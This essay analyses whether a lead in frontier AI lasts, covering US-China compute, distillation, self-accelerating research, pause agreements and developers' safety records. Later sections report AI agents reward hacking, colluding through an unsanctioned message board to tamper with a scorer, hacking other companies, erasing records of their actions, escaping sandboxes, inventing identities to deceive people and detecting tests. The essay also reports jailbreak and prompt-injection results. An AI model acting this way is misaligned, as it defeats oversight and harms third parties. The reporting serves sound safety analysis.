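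### Do followers converge on leaders?

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the answer can depend on the scale. They imagine a frontier developer that spends exponentially more on compute and a follower on a fixed budget, who gains only from better chips and algorithms. The leader's effective compute grows as $b^tC_0$ and the follower's as $a^tC_0$, where $b > a > 1$. On a measure of performance $P$, the follower catches up in the long run if

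$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^tC_0) - P(a^tC_0)\right] = 0$$

The gap always closes if $P$ has a maximum, as a test score does. If $P$ has no maximum, then under mild conditions the gap closes only when $P$ grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, which itself grows very slowly.

A lead in AI can shrink by one measure while growing by another. Suppose a follower's model makes mistakes on 10% of tasks and the leader's on 1%, and some years later the follower's is at 1% and the leader's at 0.01%. The gap in accuracy has shrunk from 9 percentage points to about 1, but the leader's model, which used to make a tenth as many mistakes as the follower's, now makes a hundredth as many. That difference will matter more than before to someone who wants an AI to work unsupervised for a month, where one mistake can ruin the job, even though someone who wants help with email will no longer care which model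 they use.

This is a problem for one well-known argument that leads don't last. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued against giving up safety rules to win the race with China. Abiri pointed out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had fallen from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and argued that it made no sense to trade lasting safety for an advantage that would soon be gone.

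Abiri was right that the lead is short. But the 2% gap was not about to close, and in 2026 CAISI still measured lags of six and eight months. The American lead can persist even if it is too small to justify much sacrifice, because American developers have more compute and keep advancing too.

### Talent, data and revenue

Talent is the easiest part of a lead to lose, since researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Talent also does little to protect the United States' lead over China. Anthropic describes Chinese researchers as world-class and doesn't list a shortage of them among China's weaknesses.

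It also argues that China is not short of data. High-quality training data takes a lot of work to produce, but a former researcher at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, said Chinese labs use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines.

Revenue matters because it pays for compute, and American companies have far more revenue and investment. Caixin Global puts private American AI investment at $285.9 billion. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, although it had doubled every year since 2022.

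Cheap open-weight models could reduce this advantage. In July 2026 Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of AI systems. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) explained that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model. But these models are popular partly because they are cheap, so their developers earn less from heavy use than an American company would.

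Revenue may be the weak point for a developer that is considering holding back. If it stops releasing models, customers can leave, and it then has less money for the chips it would need to catch up. A developer that slows its research but keeps selling its existing models would run less of this risk.

### How capabilities spread

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how Chinese developers make up for their shortage of compute, partly by smuggling chips and renting foreign hardware over the internet. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. American export rules do not prevent this because they cover the sale of chips, not their remote use.

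Distillation requires only access to the stronger model. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Anthropic also accuses them of using American models as tools in their own AI research.

The United States has responded fairly quickly to distillation. The White House issued a memorandum on it in spring 2026, a House committee unanimously passed a bill against it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a system to coordinate their defences. In China, Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) instead calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique" that American companies have relabelled as theft.

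Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Even perfect enforcement would not stop knowledge from spreading, because researchers would still publish and change jobs, and followers could still study each new product to learn what is possible.

Export controls target compute, and their effect is hard to measure. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* notes that they have not produced a large gap between American and Chinese models. It also reports that Nvidia had not sold any H200 chips to China by late April 2026 because Beijing had told companies not to buy them, so the shortage of American chips in China is partly a result of China's own policy. Anthropic blames loopholes for the gap being small, and points out that executives at Chinese labs name compute as their main constraint.

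The compute gap is much larger than the gap in models. Huawei's projected output is only a few per cent of Nvidia's, yet Chinese models are only months behind. Either compute matters less than Mertens and colleagues found, or Chinese developers have been getting a good deal of their compute and capability from elsewhere. If the second is true, closing the loopholes should make the lag grow. A lag of nine months would be consistent with a growing lag, but it is well within the range Epoch has recorded since 2023.

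### Could the American lead grow to two years?

Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China by 2028 if they blocked smuggling, the use of offshore data centres and distillation. It cites a study's estimate that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress in methods cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 in about 20 months, between early 2023 and late 2024. At that rate, a follower whose compute did not grow would need about two years, the top of Anthropic's range, to make up for having 11 times less compute. This is only a rough estimate. China's compute will grow, and a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much any one company can put into a single model.

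The widest gap Epoch has measured between US and Chinese models since 2023 was 14 months, and the average was seven, so a 12-month lead would be unusual and a 24-month lead would be unprecedented. China also has dozens of developers, as Gul points out, and the best Chinese model on Epoch's index has come at different times from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The United States would have to stay two years ahead of all of them.

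### Short leads and lasting ones

Epoch's scores for late April 2026 give a rough estimate of how long rivals would have needed to catch up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points, and the best model from another company, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 156.6. If OpenAI had stopped completely, Google would have needed a little over two months to catch up at the frontier's usual pace. The best Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, was almost 8 points behind. It would have needed about seven months at that pace, or more than nine at the slower pace of Chinese models since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Chinese developers might have taken longer without newer American models to copy, while unreleased models could have shortened any of these times.

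A company that stops for three months can expect to lose first place to another American company, much as the second premise says. The companies' track record gives less support to the third premise. Anthropic went from more than four months behind to roughly level in half a year, and OpenAI regained the top score each time it lost it. Unless AI that improves AI changes the pattern, a company that keeps its staff, income and chips has a fair chance of regaining its position.

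The American lead over China is longer. China has trailed since 2023, though rarely by more than a year. In April 2026, a three-month national pause would probably not have ended the lead, but a year-long pause probably would have. The United States would then still have had most of the world's advanced chips to help it recover. This chip advantage looks like the most lasting one on record, because Chinese chipmakers cannot yet buy the most advanced manufacturing equipment and Huawei is expected to fall further behind Nvidia in 2027.

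## Could AI that improves AI make a lead permanent?

For most of the time since ChatGPT appeared, people did nearly all the research behind new models. By late 2026, AI was doing a good part of it at Anthropic. If a leader gets a bigger research speedup from its models than a follower gets from its own, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could close it. The third premise would then be much stronger than the record of past leads suggests.

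### How the feedback works

To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write code to test it, run the test on chips and decide what to try next. A model that can do some of this work lets the company test more ideas. Some of those ideas lead to a better model, which can do more of the work. Amodei describes "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which models would build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. He wrote in November that AI could not yet do this.

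Progress won't necessarily accelerate when AI improves AI, because good ideas become harder to find. Suppose each doubling in model quality makes research 50% faster, but the next doubling takes twice as much work. Each doubling then takes a third longer than the last, and progress slows. If each doubling instead made research three times as fast, each would take two thirds as long as the last, and progress would accelerate.

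### How much research AI does

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

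Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included every developer's models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Neither explanation implies that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals.

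METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, using a model in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the compute for experiments. If AI quadruples the labour, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its research compute, so that it can test all the new ideas, progress becomes four times as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had every reason to add compute in this way, and that METR's estimate credits AI with some of the result. The dispute matters for leads, because a follower can copy a way of working more easily than it can get the chips.

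Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of research judgement in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched human judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

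Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public tests are also becoming less useful. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. So the feedback is real, but nobody has shown that it helps one company more than another.

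### From more chips to better methods

Anthropic argued in its May paper on China that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and that this leads to a durable lead. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods, which get more out of every chip. Once models do the research, more chips also let a developer run more of those models.

That last step matters because automation makes an advantage in chips more valuable than it has been so far. Under Tadepalli's formula, a leader with 11 times as much compute as a follower and an equally good research staff improves its software $11^{0.45}$, or about 2.9, times as fast. If AI does all the research, the leader's chips can also run 11 times as many AI researchers, and its software improves 11 times as fast.

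But a country's compute is split among different projects. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expected a fivefold American advantage in compute to produce a lead of only three to six months. It estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%, and pointed out that China could catch up by concentrating its chips better. Followers can also copy the methods that leaders use their compute to discover.

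The argument is even weaker between American companies. By those figures, Google has at most three times as much compute as OpenAI, and both use AI in their research.

### How far a gap can grow

A simple example shows what faster research does to a lead. Suppose the leader gains 1 unit of capability a month. The follower gains 0.8 units by its own research and also closes 5% of the gap each month by copying. If $G$ is the gap, $v$ the leader's speed, $a$ the follower's own research and $\delta$ the share closed by copying, then

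$$\frac{dG}{dt} = v - a - \delta G$$

The gap stops changing when $G = (v-a)/\delta$, which here is 4 units. The leader passed the follower's present level four months ago, so the calendar lag is four months. If the leader halts, the follower draws level after

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

or about 4.5 months. This is longer than the lag because there is less to copy as the gap closes.

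Now let AI triple the speed of research, either for the leader alone or for both.

| Leader's speed | Follower's own research | Gap settles at | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4 units | 4 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 0.8 | 44 units | 15 months | 26 months |
| 3 | 2.4 | 12 units | 4 months | 4.5 months |

If only the leader speeds up, it can eventually halt for more than two years before the follower catches up, but the gap takes years to get that wide. After one year, the gap is about 22 units, which is a lag of seven months and a catch-up time of 17 months. If both speed up equally, the lag stays at four months but represents three times as much capability.

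### *Agreements Have a Clock*

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper from November 2026, the economist Li Gan extends this kind of model to include AI that speeds up research. Capability runs from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. Better models also make research ten times more productive as capability rises from 0 to 1. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1 and covers the second half of that range in the last three months.

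The follower's capability $F_B$ grows at the rate

$$\dot F_B = a_B\,e^{\gamma_B t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} + \delta\,\max(F-F_B,\,0)$$

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed $a_B$ and grows with the follower's research capacity, at rate $\gamma_B$, and with its models' usefulness for research, $\phi$. The second term is diffusion, which closes a share $\delta$ of the distance to the leader's capability $F$ each month and stops if the follower takes the lead.

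Gan took two targets from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which judged that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. For a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time to both hold, diffusion must close 10.6% of the gap each month and supply 81% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower's own research must run at 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability. These percentages follow from the two targets, and nobody measured them. The model isn't evidence that a leader could safely halt for 12 months, because that figure was an input.

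The assumption that the follower does research at 13% of the leader's pace may favor the leader, since in this model it means the follower has only 1.7% of the leader's compute. Even under the tighter export controls that Anthropic wants, China would have about an eleventh of America's compute, which would give it 30% of the pace. In a similar case in the paper, a follower at 27% of the pace catches up in 9.1 months. A follower that also starts six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even with nothing to copy.

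Being overtaken also need not be permanent. In one scenario, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower continues and overtakes it. The leader then restarts and still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy and must rely on its own slow research. This counts against the third premise, at least for a rival that has progressed mostly through diffusion, which may not be true of China.

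Two American companies with equal compute are a different case. Whichever is slightly ahead has better models and so does faster research, which widens the gap while diffusion narrows it. In Gan's model, a small gap between them changes at the rate

$$\frac{dG}{dt} \approx (\rho v-\delta)\,G$$

where $v$ is their speed and $\rho = \ln 10$ comes from the tenfold rise in research productivity. At the start $\rho v$ is about 3% a month, far below the 10.6% for diffusion, so leads fade. Around month 12 of the 18 the two are equal, and by the end $\rho v$ is about 80%. A small lead would therefore shrink for a year and then widen quickly. The follower would still arrive soon afterwards, so the lead would last only if the winner did something decisive in between.

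### Checking a pause while chips pile up

In Gan's model, if both countries agree to pause, their capabilities stay fixed but they keep adding chips. A country that secretly resumes can therefore move faster the longer the pause has lasted. The follower needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it cheats at the start, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year and 5.7 months if it cheats after two years. A longer pause therefore leaves the leader less time to notice and respond, even though the capability gap has not changed.

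Inspections could make up for this, at a price. If inspectors detect a cheat at an average rate of $m$ times a month, and the other side has $w$ months to respond, cheating does not pay when

$$m\,w \ge \ln\frac{T-R}{C-R}$$

Here $C$ is what a country gets if both comply, $R$ is what it gets from an open race, and $T$ is what it gets from cheating successfully. Gan sets these at 2.5, 1.0 and 3.2, so the right-hand side is 0.38. No country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating. At the assumed cost of inspections, both conditions can hold only while the response time is at least 6.9 months, and the response time falls below that after 18.9 months.

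The date depends heavily on invented payoffs. Halving the cost of inspections moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If both sides also commit to the same safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. Even with the least monitoring that deters cheating, about two thirds of attempts to cheat would still succeed.

Response time shrinks because compute grows, regardless of those payoffs, so an agreement that limited chips as well as training would remove the cause. Without a limit on chips, a deal is easier to keep early in a pause and while one side is well ahead, since closer rivals have less time to respond from the start.

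### From a large lead to lasting power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a technological lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world completely. He thought a single project was more likely to gain one if AI went quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because rivals could not keep up.

At the speed in Gan's timetable, a short lag becomes a very large gap in capability. When the leader reaches the top of the scale, a country six months behind would be less than a third of the way up, and a company two months behind would be at about 60%. But the country would still be only six months behind and the company two, so the leader would have to turn its advantage into control within that time.

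Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a leader might come to produce most of the world's output even without using force. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots make growth accelerate, a follower on the same path shrinks relative to the leader. Suppose the leader's economy doubles in four years, then two years, then one year, then six months, then three months. A country that stays exactly one year behind is about 16% smaller than the leader at the end of the first doubling, half the leader's size after the third, and about a fifth of its size after the fifth.

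Lasting power also requires that nobody can undo the result. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve a set of values or an institution for an extremely long time. Rulers die and their successors change course, but people could store an AI's goals exactly, copy them and check the copies for errors. Such a system could in principle enforce a constitution or a dictator's wishes for millions of years.

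This makes lock-in conceivable, but it is little help in judging whether a six-month lead would produce it. Anthropic expects a durable lead, yet says the word "race" can give a "false impression that there is a finish line".

### Factories, theft and sabotage

AI can improve software without waiting for new buildings, but most kinds of power need factories, mines and power stations. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. If building a new weapon in quantity takes two years, a rival six months behind in AI has time to respond. Cyberattacks and better software for existing drones would not face this delay.

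Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a defence that no missile could get through. James Fearon, a political scientist, replies that states could use countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A state that keeps its nuclear deterrent can refuse the AI leader's demands even if its own AI is much worse.

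The follower might also steal the leader's best model. AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from secure against a determined state, so if they race to superhuman AI, China could get the same capabilities almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security might therefore increase the American lead. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it only to 13.5.

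Rivals who can't catch up with the leader or steal its technology could try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected states to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. States might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if necessary, go as far as strikes on data centres. If each state knew that the others would do this, none would gain by making such a bid. The three called this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

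The analogy has two weak points. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a company using its models to improve its next model may look from outside like one serving its customers. If the decisive period lasts three months, a rival may act too late if it waits for proof, or start a war by acting on suspicion. Deterrence by sabotage also works only between states. OpenAI can't attack Anthropic's data centres, though the American government could take control of either company before it became too powerful to govern.

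If sabotage does deter, a large lead is hard to turn into permanent power, and a state has less to fear from falling behind. If it doesn't, a state that believes the leading state is about to gain permanent power has a strong reason to attack. Leaders give rival states that reason when they say publicly that AI will settle the balance of power permanently.

### Each month matters more in both directions

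A pause loses more progress when AI speeds up AI research. A company that halts for three months falls three months behind an equal rival at any speed, but if research runs three times as fast, the rival makes nine months of progress at the old rate in that time. On Gan's timetable, a leader that halts for the first three months gives up about 4% of the whole scale, and one that halts for the last three gives up half of it.

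Rushing also becomes more dangerous for the same reason. A company that goes through the last half of the scale in three months has only those three months to learn how to control the models it builds there. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the leader's risk of catastrophe comes from that half. The scenario assumes that the leader's own development at full speed carries a 75% risk, and a follower racing alongside raises the total to 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and uses the freed compute for safety research, the total falls to 29%. But these figures treat the danger as over once the leader reaches the top of the scale. If the follower keeps going and is still dangerous, the pause only cuts the total from 99% to 94%.

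Restraint can lower or raise total risk depending on its timing. In Gan's model, when the leader slows down just enough to stay under a monthly risk limit, its own risk falls from 75% to 65%, ignoring the follower. But with the follower racing, total risk rises from 80% to 97%, because most of the delay comes near the end, when the follower can catch up with equally powerful and less safe models. If the leader instead spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety from the beginning, total risk falls to 41% and the leader stays ahead.

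## Are the developers who would take over less careful or worse in their values?

In Gan's model, a pause by the leader achieves little if the follower carries on afterwards and is still dangerous, so the value of a pause depends heavily on who the follower is. The fourth premise is that the follower takes fewer precautions and would use powerful AI for worse ends. Tests, audits and accidents give some evidence about precautions, but the claim about ends is mostly a judgement about governments.

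### The other American companies

If Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI or Google would probably take the lead. OpenAI doesn't look much less careful than Anthropic, and the evidence on Google is mixed.

In December 2026 the safety startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent gets credit for a task without doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

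In a test of 20 models reported in *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs. But Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0%, so cheating rates can differ more between two models from one company than between two companies.

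By this measure, a handover from Anthropic to OpenAI would be an improvement. The developers rank differently on other tests. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models were hijacked least often, at rates of 2.3% and 2.5%, followed by the Claude models. When Gray Swan tried to get help with biological weapons, single attempts succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon.

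All of these tests measure how a finished model behaves, so they can't show whether a company would delay a dangerous model, or how well it would guard one it had not released. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is meant to cover more of this. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including their testing, their protection of whistleblowers and their plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, a category the institute calls "existential safety".

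| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

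Companies score higher on the index for publishing what they do, so a secretive company can get a worse grade than its practice deserves. The index also omits Moonshot, and its evidence ends on 3 June, before the worst accident of the year. The largest gap in scores between adjacent companies is between Google DeepMind and Meta, which separates the three leading American companies from the rest. The cheating test supports this separation only for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models took the first seven places, while one of Google's came last. The company version of the argument depends on there being a careless rival. Among American companies, xAI fits that description best, since the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, but it isn't next in line to take over.

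The earlier worked example shows how much this matters. In it, the careful developer had a 20% chance of catastrophe and the rival 40%, and the rival's success was worth 60 instead of 100. Suppose the rival is instead a company much like the leader, with a 25% chance of catastrophe and a success worth the full 100. A lost lead is then worth 75, and waiting is the better choice unless the developer is more than 78% likely to lose the lead for good, compared with 29% for the original rival.

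### Chinese companies

The evidence of carelessness is stronger for Chinese developers. In its May paper, Anthropic reported that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The July index has no newer count, but none of the three Chinese companies in it had published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

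Chinese companies also appear to have few safety staff. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main companies each have five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. They write that project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities, and that people in the industry widely see slowing the development cycle as too costly. The two run a safety community in China and are seeking funding, so they have some reason to stress the shortage, but they also talk to the labs' employees.

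The best-known test, from September 2025, comes from CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI used a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. NIST reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 then complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated environment.

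DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro is still easy to jailbreak. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the model refused every direct harmful request, but low-skill attackers using jailbreaks succeeded 98–100% of the time. One public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged.

Another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did better in some tests. CAISI gave it 30 malicious hacking requests, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when the testers asked it to build working exploits without mentioning a malicious purpose, it never refused. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also did not refuse offensive hacking work in tests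 by UK AISI and CAISI.

Part of the gap between the countries is a gap between open and closed models. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters in place. It tested GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without whatever protection Z.ai adds to its service. American open-weight models can be just as weak. In Gray Swan's prompt-injection test, attackers using 15 methods hijacked Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from InternetUA, also lists open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among those that cheated most often. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both cheated more often than any of them.

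Publishing weights is a decision about safety, and it is fair to count it against a developer. But it may be a poor guide to what a Chinese developer would do if it were leading, because companies that are behind give models away partly to win users, and a leader has less need to.

A bigger problem with using refusal rates as evidence is that they only measure whether customers can misuse a model. A frontier developer also has to keep control of its most capable models, including ones that no customer ever sees, and nobody has published a comparison of American and Chinese companies on that. The tests that do exist may also be getting less reliable, because a model that detects a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went within months from almost never detecting that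 they were being tested to detecting it nearly as often as American models.

### Accidents at the most highly graded companies

The worst publicly known loss of control in 2026 happened at OpenAI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company afterwards and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It mainly covers 7 to 13 July, when OpenAI was running agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym.

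OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. They worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the test's automatic scorer. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task but gave the others information. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal the answers. They also looked for ways to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check those records.

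Anthropic has had accidents too. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI had escaped supposedly secure environments and hacked into other companies. In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reported that agents running on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British government evaluation. According to Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, they had invented human identities and used them to deceive people. Moody also describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board and impersonated its administrator with a username that swapped a Latin letter for a Cyrillic one. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months without disclosing it.

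These accidents count against the idea that the world is safe as long as the most careful companies are in the lead. The cheating behind the July attack is also common. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute found it in every one of its capability evaluations. But the accidents don't prove that OpenAI and Anthropic are more careless than DeepSeek. Their agents are more capable and they run more of them, so they have more opportunities for this kind of failure. They also let outsiders look, and a Chinese company might have had a similar accident that nobody heard about.

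METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is more direct evidence about what a careful developer's precautions achieve. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version.

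If METR is right, a less careful company with the same models would have been nearly as safe in July. The difference in care will matter more as models become more capable, but the evidence does not show how large that difference will be then. Someone who wants Anthropic to lead for safety reasons is betting that its methods will improve faster than its rivals'.

### What Beijing might require

The Chinese government could force companies to be careful even if they would not choose to be. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten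 human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on such risks from an outlet this authoritative.

The experts behind the July index thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected state regulation rather than their own leadership. One reviewer called leaving the matter to the government "complete passivity". That is a fair criticism of the companies, but it matters less if the government acts. The government may not act, since the agency has announced standards but not yet applied them, and the *Qiushi* essay isn't binding. Still, the essay's warning is hard to reconcile with the idea of a rival that doesn't see the danger.

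### Would an authoritarian leader use AI for worse ends?

Anthropic bases its case about values on what the Chinese government already does. In Xinjiang, security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to repress ethnic minorities on a scale that human officers could not manage alone. China also exports this technology, which has helped other autocrats stifle dissent. The Chinese military buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Communist Party would have been the first to have a system that finds software flaws and chains them into attacks, and could have used it against American infrastructure.

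The Chinese government's record of repression is strong evidence of what it would do with better AI, but weaker evidence that an American lead prevents it. Police can censor messages and recognise faces with a model six months behind the frontier, and China will have one whether or not American companies slow down. Repression at home also doesn't establish that a government will attack other countries. Being first matters most where the two sides use their systems directly against each other, as in hacking or war.

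Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead would put Beijing in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026) replies in *The Race to What* that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. China could lead in robotics and factory automation while the United States led in models and military software. A higher benchmark score doesn't produce drones, which also need minerals, factories, energy and trained units. Bauschard wants to know whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, is big enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures, and will outlast the next model release.

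A Chinese lead of weeks or a few months, like those American companies have held over one another, would seldom meet that standard. Hacking is the most likely exception, because software spreads immediately and a single new capability can expose many targets. A long lead while AI was rapidly improving itself would be more likely to meet it. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects to treating any Chinese lead, however small, as a disaster.

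### Power at home

The argument about values compares a Chinese government with an American one that stays within its limits. A very capable AI would strain those limits too, which is why Rendall and colleagues worried about an American monopoly. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models and have reversed those policies since 2024. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians during the American campaign against Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system.

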